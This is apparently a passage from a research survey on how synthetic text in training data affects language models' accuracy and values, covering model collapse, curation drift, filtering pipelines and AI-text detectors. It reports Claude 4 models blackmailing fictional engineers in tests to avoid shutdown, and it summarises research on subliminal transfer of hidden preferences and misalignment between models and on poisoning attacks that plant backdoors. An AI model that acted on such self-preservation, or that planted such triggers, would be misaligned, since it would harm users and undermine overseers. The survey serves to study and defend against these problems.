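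| Human share h | Error after 100 rounds | After 10,000 rounds | Extra rounds needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 4 times as many |
| 0.5 | 0.24 | 0.03 | Slightly over 4 times |
| 0.2 | 0.61 | 0.25 | 32 times |
| 0.05 | 1.06 | 0.85 | About 1 million times |
| 0 | 1.28 | 1.28 | No number is enough |

When 5% of each batch is new human data (h = 0.05), halving the error takes 2^(1/0.05) = 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, times as many rounds. Since each round is a generation of models, this convergence is too slow to be useful in practice. For roughly the first 350 rounds, the average is less accurate than it was after the first. A developer with a reliable record of which data was human could use that 5% alone and halve the error with four times as many rounds.

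### Tests on images and text

In simulations with one-dimensional data, Wang and colleagues found rates close to those in the theorem. They ran three kinds of model for up to 2,000 rounds, with h between 0.1 and 1. They also trained an image model on handwritten digits. It improved over the rounds whenever h was above zero, including at 0.25, and collapsed at zero.

For text, they took the smallest version of GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, and fine-tuned it for 50 rounds on about a million tokens per round. The human text came from Wikipedia articles, and the rest came from the previous round's model. They tried three values of h:

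| Human share h | Variety of the output | Prediction of unseen Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Fell almost to zero | Got steadily worse |
| 0.1 | Largely preserved | Kept improving |
| 1 | Largely preserved | Kept improving |

A small supply of human text prevented the collapse that happened without it. The experiment can't confirm the predicted rate, because that would take more values of h and many more rounds. GPT-2 had also finished its original training before the first round, and some of the improvement was probably adaptation to Wikipedia's style. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the usual training objective for language models doesn't directly satisfy the assumptions of their theorem. Neither measure concerns values, so a model could write varied text and predict Wikipedia well while its opinions drifted.

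### Biased people and models that lean

Wang and colleagues show from their main theorem that if the human data is biased, the chain converges on the biased answer at the same rate. A chain that learned from the unrepresentative survey participants described earlier would end up with their 75% approval of the policy, not the public's 60%. New data reduces this error only if the new participants are more representative. When the bias of incoming data shrinks as t^(−q), the error is at most of order t^(−min(p, q, h)), so the slowest of the three processes determines this bound.

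Earlier errors would persist even if a developer completely fixed the sampling problem. In the formula for averages, an error from round 10 shrinks to about a third of its original size by round 100 if h is 0.5, but nearly 90% of it remains if h is 0.05.

A lean in the models is worse, and the convergence theorems rule it out by assuming that a learner with enough data reproduces whatever it trains on. Suppose instead that each model's scores are higher by b, on average, than the scores it learned from. The human data pulls the average down and the models push it up, until the error settles at

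b·(1 − h)/h

With b = 0.5 and h = 0.2, that is 2 points. A fixed source with the same bias relative to human scores would cause an error of only 0.4. When old data stays in the mix, the error grows gradually, reaching about 0.7 after ten rounds and 1.1 after a hundred. A bias that looks harmless in any one generation can become large because each model is biased relative to the one before.

### When people choose what to keep

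People discard some of a model's answers and share others, so the next model trains on a selection. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) proves that training on such selections shifts models towards what the selectors reward.

The drift can be fast. Suppose half of a model's answers are blunt and half are flattering. Users see random pairs of answers and keep one from each pair, and the next model trains only on the kept answers. When a pair contains one of each kind, users keep the flattering one 73% of the time, a gap of 1 on the Bradley–Terry scale.

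| Generation | Share of flattering answers |
|---|---|
| Start | 50% |
| 1 | 62% |
| 2 | 72% |
| 5 | 93% |
| 10 | Over 99% |

The blunt style was chosen over the flattering one more than a quarter of the time, but ten generations of selection have almost eliminated it. If 20% of each round's training data were new human text, still half blunt, the flattering share would level off at about 80%. With 50% new human text (h = 0.5), it would level off at 61%.

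Selection can also improve a model. *Beyond Model Collapse* (Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues, 2025) shows that checking synthetic data before training on it can prevent collapse. *Escaping Collapse* (Amin, Babakniya and colleagues, 2025) bases its analysis on boosting, a technique that combines many weak learners into a strong one, and gets better results by focusing labelling on the hardest examples. This works best when there is a right answer to check against, as in a calculation. With values, the check is a judgment, so the selectors' preferences replace those of the people who wrote the original text. Someone who shares a flattering answer may still think bluntness is better. If an AI judge makes the selection, the chain optimizes for the judge's preferences instead.

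## Experiments on what synthetic training text does to a model's values

The theory of repeated retraining does not establish how a single round of training on synthetic text affects a real language model. Most experiments on this question measure the model's abilities, which a moderate amount of synthetic text tends to improve.

### Mixtures of human and synthetic text

In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) trained more than 1,000 models from scratch, with 100 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 200 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The human text came from Common Crawl. A small model from Mistral produced the synthetic text. It rephrased web pages as encyclopedia-style articles or as questions and answers, or wrote new textbook chapters on topics taken from web pages. They measured loss, the average penalty for predicting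 unseen text badly, on books, court opinions, film subtitles and other text from before ChatGPT.

For models with a billion parameters, the results compare with training on web text alone as follows:

| Human share h | Rephrased web pages | New textbook chapters |
|---|---|---|
| 0.67 | Better | Better, after about 20 billion tokens |
| 0.33 | About as good as at 0.67 | Worse |
| 0 | No better | Much worse |

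When training data was plentiful, models trained on one third rephrased pages reached a given loss 5 to 10 times faster than models trained only on web text. A finer search put the best share of rephrased text at around 30%, though it tested 20% and 50% and nothing in between. Text generated by a 70-billion-parameter model was no better for training than text generated by an 8-billion-parameter one.

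The rephrased mixtures showed no special change at one half. This fits the theory, because a faithful rewrite of a human page is very different from arbitrary data.

It is less clear how larger models would respond. Kang and colleagues found that as models grew, training on 67% rephrased text became slightly worse than training on 33%. *Characterizing Model Behavior Under Synthetic Data Training* (2025), which covers models of 410 million to 12 billion parameters, found that larger models tolerate about twice the synthetic share for the same drop in performance. It measured reasoning, retrieval and text generation rather than loss alone, and tested mixes of up to 50% synthetic text.

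Rephrasing keeps most of a page's subject matter, so h understates how much human content these mixtures contain. But it can change the attitude the page expresses. In one of Kang and colleagues' samples, the original page advertises a Porsche cooling part by listing its specifications. The rephrased version adds a recommendation, calling the part "an ideal choice" for people who want better performance. A learner trained on many such pages would overestimate how much people like things.

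### Why a low loss is weak evidence about values

Suppose 60% of people approve of something and a model learns that only 40% do. Each time the next word depends on that opinion, the mistake adds

0.6·ln(0.6/0.4) + 0.4·ln(0.4/0.6) ≈ 0.08

to the loss. If that happens once in a thousand tokens, the average loss rises by 0.00008. Kang and colleagues' formula for predicting loss from model size was off by about 0.3%, which is roughly 0.01 on a loss of 3. A model could therefore have the majority view backwards on every moral question, and the effect on its loss would be about a hundred times smaller than the error of a very good forecast.

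Tests of knowledge and reasoning use questions with agreed answers, so a high score gives little information about what a model favours when people disagree. A model may also know what most people think and still recommend something else. Researchers therefore have to measure values separately.

### Preferences that pass through unrelated data

Synthetic text can change a model's preferences even when nothing in it refers to them. Alex Cloud and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) describe the original experiment in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*. The researchers told a "teacher" model that it loved owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed any output that referred to owls, then used the rest to train a "student", another copy of the same model. The student chose owls as its favourite animal 48 percentage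 points more often than before. Numbers from a misaligned teacher also made students misaligned, even after the researchers removed numbers with negative associations.

Gisler and colleagues had teacher models, all copies of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano, paraphrase 1,000 ordinary sentences unrelated to animals. An AI judge discarded any paraphrase that changed the meaning. Students trained on paraphrases from a teacher instructed to love dolphins chose dolphins 19 points more often than students of a teacher without that instruction. The effect was 11 points for eagles, 2 to 3 points for elephants and wolves, and too small to distinguish from chance for owls. When the teacher instructed to love dolphins paraphrased insults about them, its students still chose dolphins 18 points more often.

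Checking each sentence for bias would not have caught this. But the effect depends on several conditions, and it often fails.

The most important condition is that teacher and student start from the same model. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) give a good explanation of why in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. An instruction to love owls shifts the teacher's internal activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer, in a particular direction. That shift slightly changes which number sequences it writes. A student that starts from the same model and learns to imitate those sequences acquires a similar shift, which makes it love owls too. Other models represent concepts differently, so imitating the sequences doesn't make them love owls. When Blank and colleagues removed the shift from the teacher, nearly all of the effect disappeared.

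Some preferences don't transfer even between copies of one model. Students did not acquire preferences for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes or frogs, and adding the shift for any of these animals directly to a model did not make it prefer that animal either. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) found subliminal learning in eight more kinds of task, with similar variation. When the teacher wrote summaries, the student almost always acquired a preference for whales but never one for giraffes.

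The training method also matters. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) studied low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which saves computation by training a small addition to a model's weights and leaving the original weights unchanged. Subliminal learning was strongest with additions of moderate size and vanished when training changed all the weights. It also depended on the opening instructions. One student model mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers about favourite animals when tested with the opening instructions used in training, but in only 13% when tested with none. The rate before training was 9%.

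A judge model can pass on a preference without writing any training text. In Kim and Choi (2026), *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, a student model trained only on its own answers and the judge's scores for them, yet acquired the judge's hidden preference. Kim and Choi detected no transfer when they built the judge on a different model.

These conditions make subliminal learning an unlikely problem for pretraining on the open web, where the synthetic text comes from many models and training changes all the weights. It is a bigger concern when a developer fine-tunes a model on its own output or uses a copy of the model as the judge. Gisler and colleagues suggest recording which model produced the data and testing that model for unwanted traits. Developers also need to record the prompts given to that model, because *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) found that both the model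 and its prompts affect which traits the data passes on.

### How alike the answers of different models are

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, found reasons to doubt that different models have unrelated biases, which would let some of their errors cancel when their output is combined. The researchers gave 100 open-ended requests to more than 70 models. Most models chose a river when asked for a metaphor about time. The researchers also scored how similar the answers were in meaning, with 1 for identical answers. For the 25 models they describe in detail, two different models' answers to the same request had an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82, while answers to unrelated requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2.

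Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that two answers to the same request will score as similar even if their ideas differ. They found that 20% to 32% of answer pairs with clearly different ideas scored above 0.8, one of the thresholds the original study used to count answers as nearly the same. Pairs in the original study passed that threshold two to three times as often, so answering the same request does not explain all of the similarity. They also showed that changing the prompt reliably makes answers more varied.

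The finding that models often describe time as a river held up. A river appeared in 90% of the original answers that Schaeffer and colleagues rechecked and in 81% of answers from 15 newer models. However, neither team asked people for metaphors about time, and people might choose a river nearly as often.

The important question for value learning is whether models make the same mistakes about people, and similarity of wording doesn't measure that. If the errors of 25 AI judges had a pairwise correlation of 0.5, averaging the judges would be about as accurate as averaging two independent ones, and adding more judges would hardly help.

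Jiang and colleagues also collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 answers and compared the average ratings with scores from reward models and AI judges. The scores followed human ratings less closely for answers that people disagreed about and for answers of similar quality. Some of the drop for answers of similar quality is expected, because correlations shrink when the ratings vary little. The result for disputed answers is more worrying, since developers most need to know what people think when people disagree.

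### Whose opinions models express

Surveys provide the human baseline that the similarity studies lack. Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, put 47 questions from the European Social Survey to ten commercial models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4. They compared each model's most common answer with the answers of 50,116 people in 29 European countries and Israel. For each question, the agreement score is

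1 − (distance between the two answers) / (number of options)

Average scores ranged from 0.58 for GPT-5.5 to 0.75 for Claude Opus 4.7. The lower score is unimpressive because always choosing the middle of a five-point scale would score at least 0.6 with everyone.

The models agreed more with people who were richer, better educated and from more Western countries. Country alone explained about as much of the variation between individuals as 15 social characteristics together, and country and those characteristics combined explained considerably more. The researchers asked all the questions in English, which may have favoured some countries' views.

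Models also differed in how consistently they answered. When Wightman and colleagues asked each question 20 times, Claude Opus 4.6 gave the same answer every time to 77% of the questions, compared with 15% for DeepSeek V4. Survey responses from a very consistent model could form the kind of tight cluster that misleads estimators based on where the data is densest.

These comparisons measure the lean in synthetic opinions, but they can't show where it came from. The web overrepresents some groups, developers choose which answers to reward, and earlier models' output may have contributed as well. Nobody outside the companies knows how much of the training data people wrote, so a survey can't separate these causes.

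### Text that developers write to instil values

Developers sometimes want the synthetic text to change the model's values. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, mostly from the web. For some models they added synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems faced high-stakes choices and behaved either well or badly. They tested how often each model chose the worse of two actions when playing an AI assistant.

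| Training text | Misaligned choices, situations like those in the documents | Misaligned choices, new situations |
|---|---|---|
| Web text | 45% | 40% |
| Web text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Web text plus documents about misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| Web text plus documents about aligned AI | 9% | 6% |

The improvement in new situations is important because the researchers had generated about 2,800 documents on each of the other test questions. Much of the advantage also survived later training. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on good examples made misaligned choices 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on web text. Surprisingly, after the same later training, the model trained on documents about misaligned AI behaved better than the one that had never been trained on them.

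A synthetic share of only 1% could do this because the documents were all on one subject. The filter for discussion of AI flagged about 9% of the web text, so the synthetic documents made up roughly a tenth of the text on AI, and probably far more of the text about AI systems facing such choices. The human share that matters for a particular value is the share among texts that bear on it, which can differ greatly from h for the whole dataset.

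In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) used a similar approach on Anthropic's Claude models. Some Claude 4 models had blackmailed fictional engineers in tests to avoid being shut down. The researchers concluded that safety training had not covered such situations, so the models relied on what pretraining had taught them about AI, probably including science fiction. They trained a model on stories about admirable AI and on synthetic documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%.

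Giving reasons worked better than showing good behaviour alone. The misconduct rate across three tests was 22% at the start. Training on about 30 million tokens in which an AI resisted similar temptations lowered it only to 15%, but adding explicit ethical reasoning to the answers lowered it to about 3%. Training on the most efficient dataset, 3 million tokens of Claude advising users on their own ethical dilemmas, lowered it to about 1%. In the last step of making that dataset, Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution, and without this step the rate was 19%.

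Both projects reverse the usual roles of human and synthetic text. The developer wants the model to learn from the synthetic documents, and human stories about murderous computers are the contamination. A higher h would make the result worse by the developer's standard.

That standard is different from accuracy about a population's values. Anthropic's staff chose the principles in the constitution, so a model that follows them perfectly has learned what Anthropic wants. A low blackmail rate doesn't show whether most people would approve of those principles, though a survey could help find out. The generating model may also add preferences that nobody chose. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026), on training with synthetic documents about animals, raises the possibility of models embedding their own values in such data without developers noticing.

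### Planted documents

An attacker can influence a model with a much smaller share of the data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that the number of harmful documents needed to compromise a model hardly depends on the size of the training set. They pretrained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. A fixed number of documents makes up a 43 times smaller share of the largest dataset than of the smallest. Adding human text raises h but doesn't weaken the attack in proportion.

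These attacks create backdoors, which make a model misbehave when its input contains a particular trigger. Dilution probably fails because the trigger is rare elsewhere, so almost none of the documents containing it are human-written, however much other text there is. A developer therefore can't judge the risk from the overall synthetic share, though the result doesn't show that a handful of documents could change a model's opinions on well-covered subjects.

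### Experiments with a synthetic majority

No published experiment appears to have varied the synthetic share past one half and measured directly how well the resulting models reflect people's values. Studies have covered parts of this:

| Study | Synthetic share of training text | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Kang and colleagues | 0% to 100% | Prediction of human text |
| *Characterizing Model Behavior Under Synthetic Data Training* | 0% to 50% | Task performance and calibration |
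| Tice and colleagues | About 1% | Choices in AI dilemmas |
| Gisler and colleagues | 100% of fine-tuning text | Favourite animals |
| Wightman and colleagues | Unknown | Agreement with survey respondents |

The closest experiment measures gender bias. In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) trained a model with half a billion parameters on about 28,000 human biographies from 28 professions. They then repeatedly had the model write new biographies and trained it further on those. To measure bias, they compared how often the model recognised the right profession for men and for women.

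After one round, the model's score on the MMLU knowledge test fell only from 42.1% to 42.0%, but its gender gap score rose from 13.2 to 15.8 and a broader measure of social bias rose from 0.51 to 0.65. This is evidence that bias can grow before a test of ability shows any problem.

Later rounds are harder to interpret. By the fifth, the gap had reached 19.4, but the MMLU score had dropped to 32%, so the model's ability had declined too. Those synthetic biographies were also partly human, because each began with the first 30 tokens of a human one. When the model wrote the whole biography after seeing three human examples, the gap rose to 18.8 in the second round and fell back to 13.5 by the fifth, when the MMLU score was no better than guessing. A third measure, preference for stereotyped sentences, showed no steady trend in either version. The model got better at predicting its training text,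 but that text was its own output, which may have become more predictable.

The experiment compares human biographies with mostly or entirely synthetic ones, so it can't show whether anything changes near h = 1/2. Its target is also equal treatment of men and women, which can be defined without a survey. A direct test would train models on text by people whose opinions are known from a survey, mixed with synthetic text at several values of h, and compare the models' answers with the survey. Replacing human text lowers both h and the amount of human text, so the test would need two versions. One would keep the total amount of text fixed, and the other would keep the human text fixed and add synthetic text.

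## Evidence from filtering web-scale data

The researcher sets h in a training experiment, but on the open web h depends on which pages a developer's pipeline keeps. The standard pipelines select pages for quality, not human authorship.

### From web page to training data

Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets, has documented one pipeline in unusual detail. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024), in *The FineWeb Datasets*, describe how they turned 96 Common Crawl snapshots into a training set:

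1. Extract the main text from each page's code, leaving out menus and other boilerplate.
2. Drop adult sites, pages that are not in English and pages that repeat themselves. This left about 36 trillion tokens.
3. Remove near-duplicates within each snapshot, which left 20 trillion.
4. Apply simple rules, such as dropping a page if 12% or fewer of its lines end in punctuation. This left 15 trillion, the dataset called FineWeb.
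5. Score each page with a quality classifier and keep the best. This left 1.3 trillion, called FineWeb-Edu.

A developer would then mix the result with code, books and other sources.

Selection begins with text extraction. Researchers at Apple, Stanford and the University of Washington found that three common extraction tools recover surprisingly different parts of the web, according to The Decoder's *Current language model training leaves large parts of the internet*.

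Deduplication changes what the data shows about opinion. FineWeb's method compares sequences of five words, and two documents with similarity u match with probability

1 − (1 − u⁸)¹⁴

The deduplication step has a 77% chance of matching two documents with a similarity of 0.75, but only a 5% chance at 0.5. It therefore removes most copies of a petition that 5,000 people posted, along with the evidence that 5,000 people agreed, but few of the versions that a language model has thoroughly rephrased.

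Penedo and colleagues tested their choices by training otherwise identical 1.7-billion-parameter models on different versions of the data. In runs of 28 billion tokens, three filtering rules they had devised removed 22% of the text and raised the average benchmark score by about 1%. The quality classifier had a larger effect. After 350 billion tokens, the model trained on FineWeb-Edu scored 37% on MMLU and 57% on ARC, a test of school science, while the model trained on FineWeb scored 33% and 46%.

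DCLM, another pipeline from 2024, also keeps only about 3.8 trillion of the 240 trillion tokens of web text it starts from. *FLUX* (2026) describes DCLM's last step as a classifier trained on OpenHermes 2.5 and ELI5. Language models wrote most of OpenHermes 2.5, while ELI5 comes from a Reddit forum where people explain things simply. The classifier therefore learned what good text looks like partly from synthetic examples.

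In *Nemotron-CC*, Su, Kong and colleagues (2025) objected that filters like these discard 90% of the data, which leaves too little for long training runs. They combined several classifiers, relied less on fixed rules and had a model rephrase pages. Newer pipelines also try to keep more text. *CuraWeb* (2026) reports that adding model-based filtering to a rule-based pipeline doubled the text it kept, with similar performance. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes sorting pages into quality tiers, keeping the top 45% of web tokens and repeating the better tiers more often. Its classifier reached a given performance with about a quarter less compute than DCLM's.

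### Training on everything

With enough computing power, it may be best not to filter at all. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) compared a random 670 million tokens of Common Crawl with five filtered versions, including DCLM's. Small models did better on filtered text, but for models with at least 330 million parameters, the unfiltered text gave the lowest loss after many passes over the data. They predict that the same will hold for a full archive of 240 trillion tokens once training uses around 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, about 2,000 times as many as the largest training run they cite.

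Mohri and colleagues also tested deliberate junk by adding other web documents with their words in random order, up to eight times as much as the original text. Among models with 330 million parameters, those given up to about four times as much junk as original text ended up better than those given none, and the model given eight times as much was still catching up.

This is reassuring about noise, but synthetic opinions are a different problem. Mohri and colleagues expect a model to learn the wrong capital of France if enough of its training text names Copenhagen, because such text looks normal but gives a different answer. A model-written comment that approves of something most people dislike also looks normal and gives a different answer from most people's. Their archive ends before 2023 and probably contains little AI text, and they leave open whether more AI text would do harm.

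### Do newer crawls train worse models?

Hugging Face's *FineWeb*, a web report on the same dataset, includes a direct check of its 96 snapshots. The team trained two models with 1.8 billion parameters on each snapshot, using 27 billion tokens per model. They had no reliable way to detect synthetic text, so they counted words and phrases that ChatGPT overuses, such as "delve" and "rich tapestry". Their frequency held steady until early 2023 and then rose steeply. Models trained on the latest snapshots nevertheless scored well.

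Hugging Face concluded that synthetic text did not seem to do drastic harm and might even help, but that this might not hold for much larger training runs. The newest snapshot dates from April 2024, when only about 7% of pages contained AI text, if we work back from the growth rates that Visokay and colleagues estimated. The check therefore compares an h of nearly 1 with an h of about 0.93. Scores also varied considerably between snapshots for reasons the team couldn't explain, which could hide a small effect in either direction. Benchmark scores would not have shown a shift in the opinions the models picked up.

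### Quality is not human origin

*JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) describes a production pipeline that covers Common Crawl up to October 2025 and scores every document on eight criteria, including factual accuracy, grammar and information density. Human authorship isn't one of them, and a competent language model can write text that passes all eight. The pipeline also deliberately adds synthetic data. Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, call such data "a standard component" of training.

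Sometimes synthetic text replaces human text. *Recycling the Web* (2025) uses a language model to write improved versions of pages that a quality filter has discarded, and these versions may not keep the original writer's attitude.

*Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) tested quality classifiers on pages that website owners generate to trap or mislead AI crawlers. The classifiers failed to separate generated pages from genuine ones and scored some generated text higher than genuine text. FineWeb-Edu's classifier scored one tool's output higher than ordinary FineWeb text, possibly because most of that output resembles technical documentation.

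In the clearest comparison, *One Model Is Not a Crowd*, Tripto, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected YouTube comments from 2018 and 2019, before AI text was common, and had 35 language models write comments on the same videos. They joined the comments into longer documents and ran them through filters modelled on two industrial pipelines. The filters removed more of the text from single models than of the human text or the most varied synthetic text. They evidently favour variety, which gives human text some advantage, but a developer can get the same advantage by using several models and assigning them different topics.

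Human comments varied more widely in document quality than the models' comments, which clustered in the middle. Tripto and colleagues conclude that standard filters favour structured, informative text and underrepresent social discussion. A developer who tightens such a filter to improve benchmark scores could therefore lower h in the part of the data that bears on values.

### Whose writing the filters remove

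Filtering for quality can make models worse at predicting some kinds of text. FineWeb-Edu was filtered from FineWeb using a classifier trained on the language model Llama 3's ratings of 460,000 pages for educational value. Penedo and colleagues found that models trained on FineWeb-Edu predicted Wikipedia and academic text better than models trained on FineWeb, but were worse at predicting Reddit and a collection of African American English from Twitter. They were also worse at predicting 4chan, which many developers would consider a benefit. The filter favours education and history over entertainment and travel, and it doesn't measure whether a page contains anyone's opinion.

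C4, an older dataset, excludes any page that contains a word from a list of mostly sexual terms. *Data Caricatures* (2025) cites earlier evidence that filtering with this list removes African American English disproportionately.

*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) examined that list and three other filters on sentences from Common Crawl. Among sentences that at least one filter had flagged, the list flagged 77% of those mentioning transgender people and 49% of those mentioning cisgender people. It flagged 61% of those mentioning women and 47% of those mentioning men. The list's errors therefore fall unevenly across these groups, but the rates cover only sentences that some filter had flagged, so they don't show what share of all sentences mentioning each group a pipeline would remove.

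Two annotators would have kept 88.5% of the flagged text in a sample of 500 sentences. That figure probably overstates the general error rate, because Stranisci and colleagues deliberately chose many sentences on which the automated systems disagreed. The study also records who a sentence mentions, not who wrote it, so it would count a hostile article about transgender people but not a transgender author's post about gardening. *AboutMe* (2024) gets closer to authorship by using website owners' descriptions of themselves.

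Quality filters don't reliably remove hostile text either. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025) found that most sentences classed as harmful remained after quality filtering, even though filters that compare pages with a model of good writing removed 11% to 45% of the content studied.

### How well detectors work now

Selecting human-written text requires a detector, and the best detectors are very accurate on unedited text. In *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), the commercial detectors Pangram and GPTZero made no mistakes on 200 human texts or on text from three recent models. With only 200 human texts, the true false-positive rate could still be as high as 1.5%, but that would be low enough for most purposes.

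Detectors agree less on real-world text. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) compared an earlier version of Pangram with GPTZero on 1,000 news articles. Of the 500 articles that Pangram had labelled as AI, GPTZero classified 108 as human. Nobody knows who wrote those articles, so the comparison can't show which detector was wrong. Older detectors sometimes fail completely on unfamiliar material. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) reports that when researchers varied the AI share of academic papers, one detector labelled nearly everything as AI and another labelled very little as AI, whatever the true share was.

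Detectors lose the most accuracy when text has been edited. *Humanized but Still True?* (2026) cites a test of two freely available detectors set to flag 1% of human text. They caught 91% to 94% of text that came straight from a model, but only 15% to 31% of human text that a model had rewritten. Tools called humanizers also disguise AI text. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) reports that after a humanizer processed a set of texts, Pangram's average AI score fell to between 0.03 and 0.04, and the correlation between Pangram's scores and GPTZero's fell from 0.74 to 0.19.

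A developer can catch more edited text by also removing text that a detector labels "mixed". *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) found that including "mixed" labels and accepting low-confidence labels together raised GPTZero's false-positive rate about tenfold.

A developer might want to keep human text that a model has only polished, but AI text disguised as human writing doesn't express a person's views. A detector that measures style can't distinguish the two.

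### The limit on any detector

Better engineering can't improve detection indefinitely. Let T be the total variation distance between human and model text, which is the largest difference, over all possible sets of texts, between how often people and models write a text in that set. T is 1 if the two never overlap and 0 if they are identical. Every detector flags some set of texts. If it catches a fraction s of synthetic texts and wrongly flags a fraction f of human ones, then

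s − f ≤ T

As T approaches zero, any detector ends up flagging people as often as it flags models. The limit also applies to ranking. The chance that a detector gives a random synthetic text a higher score than a random human text is at most

1/2 + T − T²/2

which is 0.875 at T = 0.5 and about 0.6 at T = 0.1.

The limit is looser for long texts and for groups of texts by one author, because small differences add up. A detector that flags 60% of an AI account's posts and 40% of a person's is nearly useless on a single post, but a majority vote over 101 independent posts would be right about 98% of the time. This matters because detectors are unreliable on very short passages, which Visokay and colleagues excluded for that reason. A dataset that records which posts came from the same account is therefore much easier to clean than one that doesn't.

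A watermark avoids the limit by deliberately making model text different. In a common design, a secret key splits the vocabulary in half at each step, and the model is made slightly more likely to choose words from one half. Someone with the key can then count the words from the favored halves. In 200 words of human text, the count would be about 100, give or take 7. If a watermarked text has a count of 140, the odds of human text reaching that count by chance are around one in 100 million. If editing destroys the pattern in half of the words, the expected count drops to 120. A test that wrongly flags 1% of human texts would still detect about 70% of such edited texts.

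It is difficult to get every model to use a watermark. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can leave it out, and others can filter a company's output by its watermark only if the company shares its key or offers a checking service. A missing watermark is therefore weak evidence that a person wrote the text.

### What a filter leaves behind

The effect of a filter on the human share depends on s, f and the starting share. After filtering, the human share is

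h′ = h·(1 − f) / [h·(1 − f) + (1 − h)·(1 − s)]

If people wrote 5,000 of 100,000 pages, a filter that removes 95% of the synthetic pages and 1% of the human ones leaves 4,750 synthetic pages and 4,950 human ones. This raises h, the human-written share, from 5% to 51%. A filter that removes 99% of the synthetic pages and the same 1% of human ones leaves only a fifth as many synthetic pages, 950, and raises h to 84%.

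| Synthetic pages removed | Human pages removed | Human share, starting from 5% | Starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1% | 84% | 99% |
| 95% | 1% | 51% | 95% |
| 72.5% | 4.5% | 15% | 78% |
| 31% | 1% | 7% | 59% |

The third row uses the error rates that Visokay and colleagues measured for the open version of Pangram on English text, and the last uses the better of the two results on rewritten text. If h starts at 5%, a filter that removes 1% of human pages has to catch almost 95% of synthetic ones to raise h above one half, where the guarantees against arbitrary contamination begin. Current detectors can probably do this with unedited text, but not if much of the text has been through a humanizer.

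Wrongly removing human pages has little effect on h′. If the 99% filter discarded half of all human pages, the human share would still be 72%, so a developer with plenty of data might reasonably choose a very strict filter. The limit on detection is another reason to choose one. At T = 0.5, a filter that keeps 99% of human pages can raise h from 5% to at most about 10%, but one that discards half of them could in principle remove all synthetic pages. The remaining pages would be the human writing least like a model's, and their authors might not be typical.

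### When the errors fall on one group

Suppose 70% of the human pages come from a majority group, 40% of whom approve of some policy, and 30% come from a minority group, 80% of whom approve. Overall, 52% of people approve. The synthetic pages make up 95% of the data and express 40% approval. We can compare a filter that wrongly removes 1% of each group's pages with one that wrongly removes 1% of the majority's and 40% of the minority's.

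| Filter | Approval in what remains, if 95% of synthetic pages go | If 99% go | If all go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same errors for both groups | 46% | 50% | 52% |
| More errors for the minority | 44% | 47% | 48% |

A better detector brings the estimate closer to the truth only when its errors are equal. Otherwise the estimate converges on 48%, and a developer would wrongly conclude that most people disapprove, even though every page in the dataset is by then human-written (h = 1).

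The 40% is an assumption, but large gaps occur. For instance, the open version of Pangram had a false-positive rate about six times as high on mixed-language pages as on English-only ones. Quality filters add their own errors, which compound with the detector's. If a detector keeps 72% of a group's pages and a quality filter then keeps half of those, 36% remain.

A developer who knows the filter's error rates can correct for them. In the example, giving each surviving minority page 0.99/0.6 = 1.65 times the weight of a majority page restores the balance between the groups. The developer can measure the rates on pages from before 2022, as Visokay and colleagues did for different kinds of page. But the developer still has to know which group each page belongs to and assume that the filter keeps a fair sample within each group. Reweighting can't correct for a filter that removes the minority's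 angry posts and keeps the polite ones.

### Reweighting by detector score

Instead of removing suspicious text, a developer can give it less weight. Drayson, Yilmaz and Lampos (2025), in *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse*, tested this on two small models, GPT-2 and SmolLM2, with 117 million and 360 million parameters. They fine-tuned the models on Wikipedia text through nine rounds of retraining. In each round, between a third and a half of the text was human, and the learner wasn't told which. They trained their own detector, which was about 95% accurate on familiar kinds of text and 86% on unfamiliar ones, and drew training examples with probability proportional to

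(1 − q)ᵇ

where q is the detector's estimate that a model wrote the text and b, at least 1, makes the preference for human text stronger.

In all twelve set-ups, the final model predicted human text better than one trained on all the data. Its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was 1.5% to 7.4% lower in eleven set-ups and 26% lower in the twelfth. When half of the text was human, the method beat a perfect filter that removed every synthetic example. Some of that advantage may come from repetition, because the method draws one and a half times as many examples as the pool contains.

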